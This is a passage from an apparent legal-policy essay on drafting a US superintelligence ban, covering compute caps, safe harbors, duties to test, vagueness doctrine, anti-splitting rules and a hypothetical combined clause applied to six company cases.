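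In a later article, Wagner (2004) argues that laws often make this worse. They don't require companies to assess the harm they might cause, and they penalize the companies that do by regulating them more. She also argues that when the stakes are high, companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

Missing evidence is easier to produce later under a capability ban than under the law on toxic products. An illness may appear decades after exposure, when nobody can run the missing study on the person who became ill. But a regulator that obtains Company E's model can test it within weeks, provided the company hasn't deleted it.

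### A duty to test

The obvious remedy is to require the tests and fine any developer that skips them, whatever the results would have been. In the example, the developer with a 20 percent risk gains $280 million by not testing. If the government has a 30 percent chance of discovering the project, and then a 90 percent chance of proving that a test is missing, the fine has to exceed $280 million ÷ 0.27, or about $1.04 billion, to outweigh that gain. If every developer has to file its results before it uses a model, the regulator will notice a missing report without an investigation, and the fine only has to exceed $280 million ÷ 0.9, or about $310 million.

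The smaller fine works only for developers the regulator knows about. A legislature could require developers to register runs well below the cap, as MIRI's draft does through monitoring, and apply the duty to test to those who register.

It could also adapt Wagner's proposal. In a civil case, a developer that skipped a required test would have to prove that it didn't know what the test would have shown. In the example, testing would be worthwhile for the developer if the government's chance of success rose at all above one in three. A criminal court couldn't use this rule so easily, because the prosecution has to prove what the developer knew.

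A duty to report results, unlike a duty to test, can reduce testing. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) models a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers are suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the company can't hide a bad result, so testing is less valuable and it tests less. Either system can be better for society.

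The condition requiring a developer to stop and report an alarming result is a disclosure duty of this kind. By itself, it would make Company E less willing to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt regulators know enough to do so. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

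A drafter could make the same mistake with AI. If the statute required tests that gave the model ten hours to solve a research problem, developers might avoid finding out what it could do in a hundred. The regulator therefore needs authority to add tests and send its own testers, and the duty to test should cover intermediate versions as well as the finished model.

### Chips designed to fit an export limit

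Companies' responses to numerical limits in other fields give some idea of what a compute cap would do. The closest example in technology is the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

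By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. Nvidia could legally sell both without a license. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues list among the near-frontier models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

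In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought both chips under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400. The H20 could read memory faster than the H100, which is useful for running models. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license for the H20 too.

This history covers one company's products and has no comparison group, so it can't show how often firms respond this way. But it shows that a capable engineering firm can redesign a product around a numerical limit within weeks and keep much of its value by improving what the limit doesn't measure. AI developers could do the same with distillation and better data, though they have less control than a chip designer, who knows what a modified chip will do before making it.

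The export limits also worked like a safe harbor, because a chip below the limits was legal to sell no matter how useful it turned out to be. The government took a year to change the rule for the A800 and H800, and it couldn't recover the chips Nvidia had already sold. A legislature that relied on a safe harbor for superintelligence might have less than a year to change its rule.

### Mergers below the reporting threshold

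Large companies in the United States have to notify the antitrust authorities before they merge. In December 2000, Congress raised the main size threshold for these notices from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. Mergers that substantially reduce competition remained illegal at any size, so the change shows what happens when liability stays in place but the authorities stop receiving routine notice of many smaller mergers.

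*Stealth Consolidation* (Thomas Wollmann, 2019) compares mergers that the new threshold exempted from notification with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to harm consumers, rose sharply among the exempt deals relative to the larger ones. This comparison makes the study better evidence than the chip example, because a general change in the economy should have affected both groups.

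The same thing could happen under a compute cap with outcome liability. Suppose the regulator inspects only runs above the cap, and Company E's chance of being detected below the cap falls from 30 to 5 percent. With an 80 percent chance of proof, the expected sanction is $0.8 billion, so continuing is profitable. The company would still be legally responsible for a dangerous model, but its incentives would be close to those under a safe harbor. This is a strong reason to set the monitoring threshold well below the cap.

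Wollmann's result may overstate the problem for AI. Antitrust authorities can sue to break up a merger, but merging doesn't usually lead to prison or forced dissolution. Developers facing those penalties might be more careful even when detection was unlikely. But the result may also understate the problem, because customers and competitors can notice when a business changes owners, while a company can keep a model entirely on its own servers.

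### Insider trading plans

American executives may not trade their company's shares based on important information that the public doesn't have. Rule 10b5-1, adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, gives them a defense if they trade under a plan made before they had the information. For example, an executive can arrange in January to sell 1,000 shares on the first day of every month, and keep selling in June even if she has learned by then that profits are falling.

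The original rule had no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan one day and sell the next. *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), by the accounting researcher Alan Jagolinzer, examined about 117,000 trades by more than 3,400 executives at some 1,200 companies. Executives' sales under plans tended to come after good performance and before bad performance, and they did better than sales by colleagues who had no plan. According to press reports of his early results, planned trades beat the market by about 6 percent over six months and the others by 1.9 percent.

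David Larcker and colleagues later studied more than 20,000 plans in *Gaming the System* (2021). The suspicious pattern was strongest for plans that covered only one trade or started trading soon after the executive adopted them. Neither study could observe what the executives knew, so some of the well-timed sales may have been luck. But luck doesn't easily explain why the pattern was stronger when the wait was short.

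The Commission kept the defense in its December 2022 reform but made it harder to abuse. Directors and officers must now wait 90 to 120 days before the first trade and certify, when they adopt the plan, that they have no inside information. They can rely on only one single-trade plan in any twelve months.

The trading rule is more like a safe harbor with a knowledge condition than a simple compute limit, and an AI developer could exploit the same weakness. If Company E's defense lasts until it learns what its model can do, the company can use the model to work on a successor before running the test that would reveal those capabilities. A waiting period would help here too. The statute could forbid using a new model in AI research until the developer has completed the required tests and the regulator has had, say, 30 days to read the results.

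A court would still have to decide what the developer knew, and the history of the trading rule gives little reason to expect quick enforcement. In 2024, more than two decades after the defense was created, a jury convicted Terren Peizer, the former chairman of the health company Ontrak, in the Justice Department's first insider trading prosecution based exclusively on trades under prearranged plans.

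## Whether developers can know in advance what is illegal

A penalty deters a developer only if the developer can tell which acts it applies to. Lawyers call this predictability legal certainty. It includes *fair notice*, which means that people can learn from a law what it forbids before they act. It also includes protection from *arbitrary enforcement*, which requires wording that stops a prosecutor from deciding case by case what counts as a crime. Finally, a ban on *retroactive punishment* stops a state from punishing an act that was legal at the time, or from raising the penalty afterwards.

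American courts can strike down a criminal law that gives too little notice of what it prohibits or leaves too much to officials' discretion. The Supreme Court struck down a clause of a federal law on these grounds in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The law imposed at least 15 years in prison on people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies, and the clause counted any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to others as a violent felony. One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun, and judges had to decide whether that crime was risky enough by imagining how people ordinarily commit it. The Court had already tried four times to explain the clause, and lower courts still disagreed about it. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that the clause left unclear both how to estimate the risk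 and how much risk was enough.

A ban on systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" raises both problems the Court found in Johnson v. United States, because a court has to decide how to measure performance and how much of it is too much. But Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a word like "substantial" to what a defendant actually did. A superintelligence ban applies to an actual model that experts can test, which makes it easier to defend than the clause struck down in Johnson. Showing that the ban obviously covers a machine better than everyone at everything would not be enough, since the Court rejected the idea that a vague law is valid just because it clearly covers some cases.

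Europe has a similar rule in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A Greek court convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after he visited a neighbor to discuss religion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his religious freedom but not Article 7. It accepted that many laws are imprecise and that people may need to read court decisions as well as the text to learn what is illegal. Greek courts had published enough decisions on proselytism for him to do that. No court has decided a superintelligence case, so the first defendant would have only the text of the law.

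### What "most domains" leaves open

Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of their bill covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The September 23 definition, quoted by Common Dreams, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The newer wording is narrower and somewhat clearer, since "most" at least suggests more than half, but neither version specifies which humans a system must be compared with.

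In a hypothetical example, an agency divides intellectual work into ten domains and tests a model in each. The results depend heavily on which group the model is compared with.

| Compared with | Domains where the model matches or exceeds humans | Domains where it exceeds them | September 3 wording | September 23 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average adult | 9 | 9 | Probably banned | Banned |
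| A typical professional in each domain | 6 | 4 | Probably banned | Not banned |
| The best specialist in each domain | 2 | 1 | Probably not banned | Not banned |

The developer could know every one of these scores and still not know whether it owned a superintelligence.

The bill's text may also differ from its sponsors' description. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering a system that beats humans in most domains *or tasks*. If that is right, Company D is less safe than it seemed. Suppose the agency lists 1,000 tasks, and 600 of them fall under programming, mathematics and statistics. A model that beats humans only at those 600 would exceed them in three of ten domains but in 60 percent of the tasks, so its legality would depend on how the agency wrote the list.

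Drafters don't agree on the concept either. A separate Senate bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence to include long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation. President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" in government documents wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", Common Dreams reports. A statute that banned superintelligence without defining it could therefore be read as banning even chatbots.

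### How readings and test scores can differ

Journalists have described the bill's definition in different ways. The Los Angeles Times describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without mentioning domains, while Roll Call describes one that exceeds human cognition across domains. Roll Call adds that superintelligence generally means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. Under the September 3 wording, however, a system that only matched humans across a broad range of domains, AGI in Roll Call's terms, would have counted as a superintelligence.

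Defining superintelligence by a test instead of in words would help developers know what is illegal only if the statute also specified how to run the test. A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. If a model scored 60 percent with the regulator's harness and 97 percent with one its developer designed, the developer would not know which score counted unless the statute specified the harness.

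Under a ban on any system that scored above 95 percent, this model would be legal with one harness and illegal with the other. A drafter who wants certainty therefore has to specify the harness, the time limit and the number of attempts as well as the score.

The differences between news reports are limited evidence of how courts would rule, because journalists shorten definitions to fit an article, whereas a judge would have the full text and expert witnesses. Still, a company choosing a training run has to predict the judge's decision before anyone can test the model.

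### Standards, and what a guilty mind can fix

The usual reply is that many laws rely on standards, and people manage to follow them. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen convicted under antitrust law complained that its criminal provisions depended on a matter of degree. Justice Holmes answered that people's fates often depend on whether they estimate a matter of degree as a jury later will.

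Courts are less willing to excuse businesses than ordinary people for not knowing what a law prohibits. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that he couldn't have known that some of his products legally counted as medicines. The European Court of Human Rights held that professionals can be expected to take special care and get legal advice. American courts apply a looser vagueness test to economic regulation, partly because a company can consult the law and sometimes ask the regulator what it means. Company D has lawyers, and its whole business is the activity the law restricts.

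This reply works better for law with a long history. Antitrust lawyers can study more than a century of judgments, while a superintelligence ban might produce very few cases, and its supporters hope that none will involve a finished superintelligence. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, adds that a ban has to apply before the harm occurs, because if it defines the forbidden system only as one that leads to extinction, nobody will be left to enforce it. The essay recommends clear thresholds and strict liability for dangerous precursors. Its objection applies less to the Sanders–Casar bill, which covers systems *able* to disempower humanity, whether or not they have done so.

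Requiring knowledge or recklessness also reduces the unfairness. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill's prison terms apply to recklessness by certain company decisionmakers and by individuals outside companies. An engineer who had no reason to expect the result would not face prison.

But an engineer may be ignorant of the facts or of what the law means. Before the final tests, Company D's engineers don't know that their model can do AI research, and a mental element protects them from punishment. After the tests they know what the model can do, but they may not know what the law means by "most domains" or "greatly accelerate", and ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. A mental element therefore does little for an engineer who has read borderline results and has to decide quickly whether to keep using the model.

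Recklessness is also a somewhat vague standard. If engineers start a training run that they think has a 3 percent chance of producing a forbidden capability, a jury would decide whether that was reckless by weighing how bad the result could be against the reasons for training the model. Scalia accepted this kind of judgment about real conduct in *Johnson*, but the engineers can't be sure beforehand how a jury would decide.

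European law compares models with other models, so it doesn't have to choose a human comparison group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A tester can run both models on the same problems. But the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so a developer can't be sure what it will be when training ends. This uncertainty is tolerable when the consequence is extra safety duties, but it would be much harder to justify if developers faced prison.

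### How certain is the cap?

Under the cap, Company D avoids most of these problems, but how certain it can be that it is complying depends on how the law counts operations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act let providers estimate the count by any method, provided that in their best judgment the result is accurate within 30 percent of the figure they report. Providers must also document their assumptions.

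If Company D's 8 × 10^24 FLOP were an estimate of this kind, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is 4 percent above the cap. To keep the entire range legal, the company would have to report no more than

10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

and it would be certain that it had broken the cap only if it reported more than 10^25 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25. Between those figures, a developer with a perfectly acceptable estimate could be on either side of the line.

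Doubt about the compute count favors a company when a prosecutor has to prove that it exceeded the cap, but can hurt the company when it claims a safe harbor and has to prove its own compliance. Allowing a 30 percent margin before anyone is punished would protect honest companies, but developers would soon treat 1.3 × 10^25 as the real cap. It would be better to prescribe one counting method in advance and accept its result as final.

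That method must also specify which operations count. The European guidelines say an exhaustive list isn't feasible, but that providers should generally include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It needn't count computation used for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety evaluations, or failed experiments that contributed only to its researchers' knowledge.

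Whether Company D exceeds the cap could depend on these details. Suppose that, besides its 8 × 10^24 operations, it had spent 2.5 × 10^24 generating text with another model and kept a tenth of that text. Its total would be 8.25 × 10^24, under the cap, if it counted only the operations behind the text it kept, but 1.05 × 10^25, over the cap, if it counted all the operations spent generating text. If it had made all the text public, it might not have to count any of those operations, even though its model would be the same. The list of exclusions may also change as technology evolves, according to the guidelines.

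Regulators can also change the threshold. The European Commission's working paper set the threshold for calling a model "general-purpose" at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison. The final guidelines raised it tenfold, to 10^23, as PPC Land reports. This change eased the requirements for providers, but they had 15 days to take account of it, because the guidelines appeared on July 18, 2025, and the duties began to apply on August 2.

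### Lowering the cap during or after a run

A cap that stays fixed while training methods improve permits increasingly capable models, so a legislature will probably have to lower it. Suppose it cuts the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP five weeks into Company D's eleven-week training run. The company has by then used about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the new limit.

The United States Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, as does Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state therefore can't punish the company for operations it performed while they were legal, but it can make continuing a crime. The statute should make this distinction explicit, because a court could read a rule against "training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP" as covering the first five weeks as well.

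If the change comes after training has ended, the completed run stays lawful, but keeping the model may become illegal. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man in Georgia had legally bought liquor for use at home before the state banned possessing it. The Supreme Court held that the ban wasn't retroactive because it punished him for keeping the liquor after the law changed, not for buying it. On the same reasoning, a new law could require Company D to give up a model it had trained legally.

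An agency can also make it hard for developers to know what is illegal by changing how it interprets a cap without changing the number. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a stricter policy on isolated swear words and brief nudity, then applied it to programs that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the resulting orders because the networks hadn't had fair notice. A regulator would face the same objection if it decided, after Company D's run, that discarded synthetic data counts toward the cap.

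**Notice periods.** American agencies must normally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, which isn't long enough for a developer to finish an eleven-week run. Since developers allocate chips three to four weeks before a large run, about 15 weeks' notice would let most runs of this size finish if they were firmly planned when the change was announced. It would also give everyone else 15 weeks to start a run under the old cap. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about 40 percent in those 15 weeks.

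Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Developers would have no way to know the end date in advance. S. 2938 is more protective in one respect, because a regulator could replace its 10^26 figure only through a rule that Congress approved. Developers would have public warning of any change, but an outdated figure would be harder to correct.

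The AI Act gave providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's guidelines don't require them to retrain those models if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. A company in the middle of a training run got much less protection. If it was training a systemic-risk model for release, it had to tell the Commission within two weeks, although the Commission couldn't impose fines for another year.

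Two years is reasonable for paperwork but far too long for a model that may be able to automate AI research. A superintelligence ban could instead protect the developer from punishment but require it to lock the model away immediately.

A law that lets old models continue must also define when an altered model counts as a new one. Under the European guidelines, as Slaughter and May explain, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Applied to a protected model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that test would let the owner add almost 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, over twice what the new cap of 10^24 allows for an entire model. The limit on further training of protected models should therefore be close to zero.

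### Asking before training

Company D could remove some of the remaining doubt by asking the government for a ruling. The American tax authority issues private letter rulings, which generally bind the agency if the taxpayer described the transaction accurately and carried it out as described. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, a company can ask the Justice Department about a planned transaction. The department must answer within 30 days, and a favorable opinion creates a rebuttable presumption that the transaction is legal.

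Europe's AI rules offer weaker assurance. The Commission encourages informal contact with its AI Office while a model is in training, but the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, which may also reduce a fine. Complying with harmonized technical standards, once they exist, will create a presumption of conformity.

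The Sanders–Casar bill would give developers something closer to an advance ruling once its department was operating. Companies would submit plans before development, and Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. But the department could approve only what companies had shown it. According to Tom's Guide, it could also order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system, so an approved plan presumably wouldn't guarantee that the company could keep the model.

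A binding ruling could tell Company D whether discarded synthetic data counts toward the cap, or whether doing 70 percent of a company's research amounts to "automating" it. Those are questions about the law. For the question about the model, the ruling has to be conditional. It might say:

> The company may train this model with up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It must give the model the listed research test after each quarter of the run, and stop if the model completes more than half of the projects.

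An advance ruling from the regulator gives a developer a rule it can follow without knowing how training will turn out. The ruling should cover only one run, since one that developers could reuse for years would become an outdated safe harbor. It should lapse if the developer misdescribed its plan or changed its training method. The regulator would also have to answer within about a month, because a developer that has reserved thousands of chips can't wait half a year.

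### Before training, during it and after the tests

The table shows what a developer with an accurate compute count can know under each rule. It assumes that the cap stays the same and that nobody has obtained a ruling.

| Rule | Before training | During training | After capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | The run will be lawful if it stays under the cap | The run remains lawful; if the defense has a knowledge condition, an obvious warning ends it | The model can't lead to liability under a pure defense; with a knowledge condition, the developer must stop and report |
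| Rebuttable presumption | The government will have to rebut the presumption, but the developer can't know whether it will be able to | Intermediate results show whether rebuttal is becoming likely | A clear result usually settles the question; a borderline one leaves it to the standard of proof |
| Outcome liability | The developer knows what is forbidden if the law lists tests and scores, but has to forecast the model's results | Intermediate results improve the forecast | The result settles the question if the law lists tests; otherwise a court has to interpret the definition |

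Before training, a safe harbor gives developers far more certainty than a rebuttable presumption or outcome liability. A presumption gives less certainty than its name suggests, because developers know who has the burden of proof but not what the evidence will be. Listed tests help under both alternatives, but a company could understand them perfectly and still train a forbidden model by accident.

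A developer can reduce this uncertainty during the training run by testing intermediate versions of the model. If the model completes 5 percent of research projects halfway through the run and 8 percent at three-quarters, the developer has fairly good grounds to continue. If the rate instead jumps from 5 to 35 percent, the developer still can't tell how capable the finished model will be, but it has enough reason to stop and ask whether it may continue.

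After the tests, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the law means, and a regulator can remove much of it by ordering the company in writing to stop using the model. Company D then doesn't have to guess how a court will interpret "most domains". It can challenge the order while the model stays switched off, and a prosecutor can charge anyone who knowingly ignores the order.

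## Combined rules tested on six cases

A legislature could combine the three rules by applying different ones to training runs of different sizes, and end all protection once a developer knows it has built a superintelligence.

MIRI's draft already requires monitoring for some runs and prohibits larger ones. The hypothetical clause below uses size to decide liability as well. It keeps the 10^25 FLOP cap from Company D's country and adds a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

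> (1) Nobody may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model.
>
> (2) A developer that used less than 10^23 FLOP to train a model has a complete defense to penalties and damages under this Act for that model.
>
> (3) A developer that used between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP must register the run and carry out the required tests. If it does, courts and the regulator must presume that the model is lawful. The government may rebut this presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the model has a banned or precursor capability.
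>
> (4) All protection under (2) and (3) ends when the developer learns that the model has such a capability, or sees results that would make this obvious to a reasonable developer. The developer must then immediately stop training and using the model, secure every copy and all test records, and report to the regulator within three days.
>
> (5) A developer that does all of this on time faces no penalty for training the model, or for holding it until the regulator gives instructions. Prosecutors may not use the report against anyone who made it.
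>
> (6) Subsections (2), (3) and (5) don't protect a developer that set out to build a banned or precursor capability, or that avoided a test because it suspected the result. A court must count separate training runs as one if a main purpose of separating them was to stay under a limit and the developer had no other substantial reason to do so.
>
> (7) The regulator may test any model, and may lock away or destroy one that has a banned or precursor capability, even if its developer has a defense.

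The count should include integer operations and the training of any model the developer builds on. A developer that isn't sure which operations count could ask for an advance ruling.

At the price Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so the complete defense would cover many university projects and small firms. If approaching superintelligence takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, as in the earlier illustration, the lower limit leaves a 2,000-fold margin. That margin would disappear in a little over four years if methods became six times as efficient each year. The lower limit should therefore expire after two years unless the regulator renews or reduces it.

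Between the two limits, the presumption favors the developer, unlike the European one, which puts models above a threshold under stricter rules. But it protects the developer less than the complete defense. If the government proves that a model in this range has a precursor capability, it can fine the developer even if the developer didn't know, unless the developer reported the capability as soon as it found out. Below the lower limit, an honest developer pays nothing until it learns of the capability. Whatever the model's size, a prison sentence requires knowledge or recklessness.

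### When the duty to stop begins

Companies and outsiders can disagree about whether a company has crossed a line like this. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and when automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

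If a statute used that threshold, Anthropic could argue that nothing was obvious yet, with some support from the evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

A test score is a better trigger. If the duty to stop began when a model completed more than half of 40 standard research projects, Company D would have to stop when its engineers read that the model had completed 31, and nobody would need to estimate how fast the whole company was progressing. The clause should keep its broader wording about obvious results for capabilities that no listed test covers.

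### Splitting a run to get under a limit

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Somebody with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, each of which would be legal by itself. Section 5324 of title 31, reproduced in govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to split up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, to attempt to do so, or to help someone else do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

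In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000 returned with $100,000 in cash. After learning about the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he was avoiding the reports but said he didn't know that splitting the money was a crime. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction 5–4, because the law then punished only people who acted "willfully", and the majority read this as requiring knowledge that the splitting was illegal.

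The decision came in January, and in September Congress added a penalty provision to section 5324 without that word. Prosecutors must still prove the purpose of avoiding a report, but not that the defendant knew splitting was banned. A compute law should make the same choice explicitly. If an engineer knows about the cap and divides a run to get under it, ignorance of the rule against dividing runs shouldn't be a defense.

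But purpose alone would be a bad test for compute, because every developer that respects the cap intends to stay under it. Tax law has the same problem, since people may legally arrange their affairs to pay less tax.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the owner of a company wanted to take out valuable shares without paying tax on them as a dividend. She moved the shares into a new company, which she closed six days after creating it. She had followed the wording of the rules on corporate reorganizations, but the Supreme Court held that this wasn't the kind of reorganization Congress meant, because the new company had no business purpose. Since 2010, the American tax code has required certain transactions to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and to have a substantial purpose, both apart from any saving in federal income tax. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies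 when saving tax was a main purpose and no one could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action.

The clause above follows this two-part approach. If Company D trains two halves of a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and then joins them, the court asks why it trained them separately. Without a good engineering reason, the court counts them together, and the total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the cap. If the company instead trains five successive models, each replacing the last in its products, it has an ordinary commercial reason for separate runs, so the court doesn't add them together. The duty to stop still applies if one of those models can automate AI research.

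In 2017, a Treasury watchdog found that tax investigators had used the structuring law mainly against people whose money came from legal businesses, and Congress restricted seizures in such cases in 2019. Under a compute law, investigators could similarly find it easier to pursue a harmless company with untidy training records than a dangerous one with good lawyers. The prosecution should therefore have to prove that the company had no other substantial reason for its actions.

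### The six cases

The table applies the combined clause and the three simple rules to six cases. It assumes the statute prohibits possessing a model that completes more than half of the 40 standard research projects. Under the presumption and outcome liability, fines require no fault, but prison requires knowledge or recklessness. All the runs use less than 10^25 FLOP.

| Case | Pure safe harbor | Rebuttable presumption | Outcome liability | Combined clause |
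|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company D finds an unexpected jump after training (8 × 10^24 FLOP) | Not liable; may keep using the model | Its tests rebut the presumption; fine | Fine; prison possible if it keeps using the model | No penalty if it stops and reports |
| Company F aims for automated research through better algorithms (8 × 10^24) | Not liable | Presumed lawful until the government proves the capability | Fine and possible prison, even for an attempt | No protection, because of its aim |
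| Company G's model reaches the limit only with 1,000 times the usual computation in use (5 × 10^24) | Not liable | Depends on the computation allowed in the test | Depends on how the statute defines a capability | Presumed lawful until results show the capability; then it must stop and report |
| Company H runs no tests (6 × 10^24) | Not liable | Presumed lawful until the regulator tests the model | Fine if the model is over the limit; knowledge is hard to prove | Fine for the missing tests; no presumption |
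| Company J's model is superhuman only at predicting protein structures (9 × 10^24) | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable, unless this skill is a listed precursor | Not liable, with the same exception |
| Company K publishes a model (7 × 10^24); Company L adds 2 × 10^24 and crosses the limit | Neither is liable | L liable once the government proves the capability | L liable; K liable only if the law covers easily modified models | L must stop and report; K is protected if its model passed tests for easy modification |

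### Surprises and deliberate efforts

The combined clause deals well with Company D's original surprise, because the engineers escape punishment and the regulator gets the model. A late discovery is harder to handle. Suppose the model completed only 12 of the 40 projects in its final tests, and the company sold access to it for four months before a customer found a new way of instructing it and got it to complete 26. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the company now knows the model can do more than those tests showed.

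Under outcome liability, Company D was arguably in breach for those four months, though nobody could have told it at the time. The combined clause starts the three-day period when the company receives the customer's results. But stopping all use at once would also cut off customers who rely on the model for translation or accounting. The regulator should be able to give written permission for limited use, for instance with AI research blocked, while it checks the results.

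Company F has a training method six times as efficient as the usual one, but it loses its protection because it plans to create an automated researcher. Using better algorithms isn't a form of avoidance. A developer that uses them to make a cheaper customer-service model has done nothing the ban aims to prevent, and punishing efficiency as such would make most AI research illegal.

That aim will often be hard to prove. Companies have many commercial reasons to train models to program, and programming is also a large part of AI research. A memo would help a prosecutor, but the training data might be better evidence. If a third of the exercises in Company F's reinforcement learning were AI research projects, the company could hardly claim it wanted only a customer-service model. An ordinary programming assistant leaves much more doubt, so a company training one should keep the presumption.

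Company F could also find its method by running 500 experiments of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, a total of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. No per-model limit restricts these experiments because each is below the lower limit, and the company has a scientific reason to keep them separate.

How much this gap matters depends on a dispute about what made Anthropic's progress faster. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and stressed that this number was very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computation for their experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's own share below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which

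software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

so doubling the computation for experiments, with the same labor, makes progress about 37 percent faster. The estimate assumes that Anthropic did increase its research compute in this way. If it's right, a yearly limit on each company's total research compute would restrain Company F more than a test of its purpose. Such a limit would also burden every company that runs large numbers of harmless experiments.

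### Heavy use and missing tests

Company G's model completes 5 of the 40 projects with $5 of computation per project, 11 with $50 and 17 with $500. If the next tenfold increase also adds six, the model will complete 23 projects, more than half, with $5,000 each. A large company might well pay $5,000 for work that takes a researcher several days.

This makes no difference under a safe harbor based on training compute. It can under the other rules, but only if the statute or the regulator specifies how much computation a test must allow. Testing all 40 projects at $5,000 each would cost $200,000, about 6 percent of what Company G spent on training, which seems a reasonable requirement for a run of this size. The pattern in the cheaper tests should trigger the more expensive test but not, by itself, the duty to stop, because performance often levels off, as Ord argues.

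Customers may spend more than the developer did. If a customer spends $50,000 per project and crosses the limit, that customer is using a prohibited capability, and Company G must act once it learns of this. A company can cap the computation for each task if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has handed out copies.

Company H ran no tests. Under the combined clause, it pays a fine for failing to test its model and loses the presumption. Losing the presumption doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so the regulator still has to test it. If the model completes 8 projects, Company H has broken only the testing rule. If it completes 31, the company also faces a fine for possession and can't claim the protection for developers that report.

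The result would be different if Company H had used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the lower limit. It would then have no duty to test, and would keep its complete defense unless it suspected something and avoided finding out. A developer who had done nothing illegal could therefore have a dangerous model without knowing it. The large margin makes this unlikely while the limit is new, and requiring every small project to test would remove most of the benefit of having a lower limit.

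### Narrow systems and published weights

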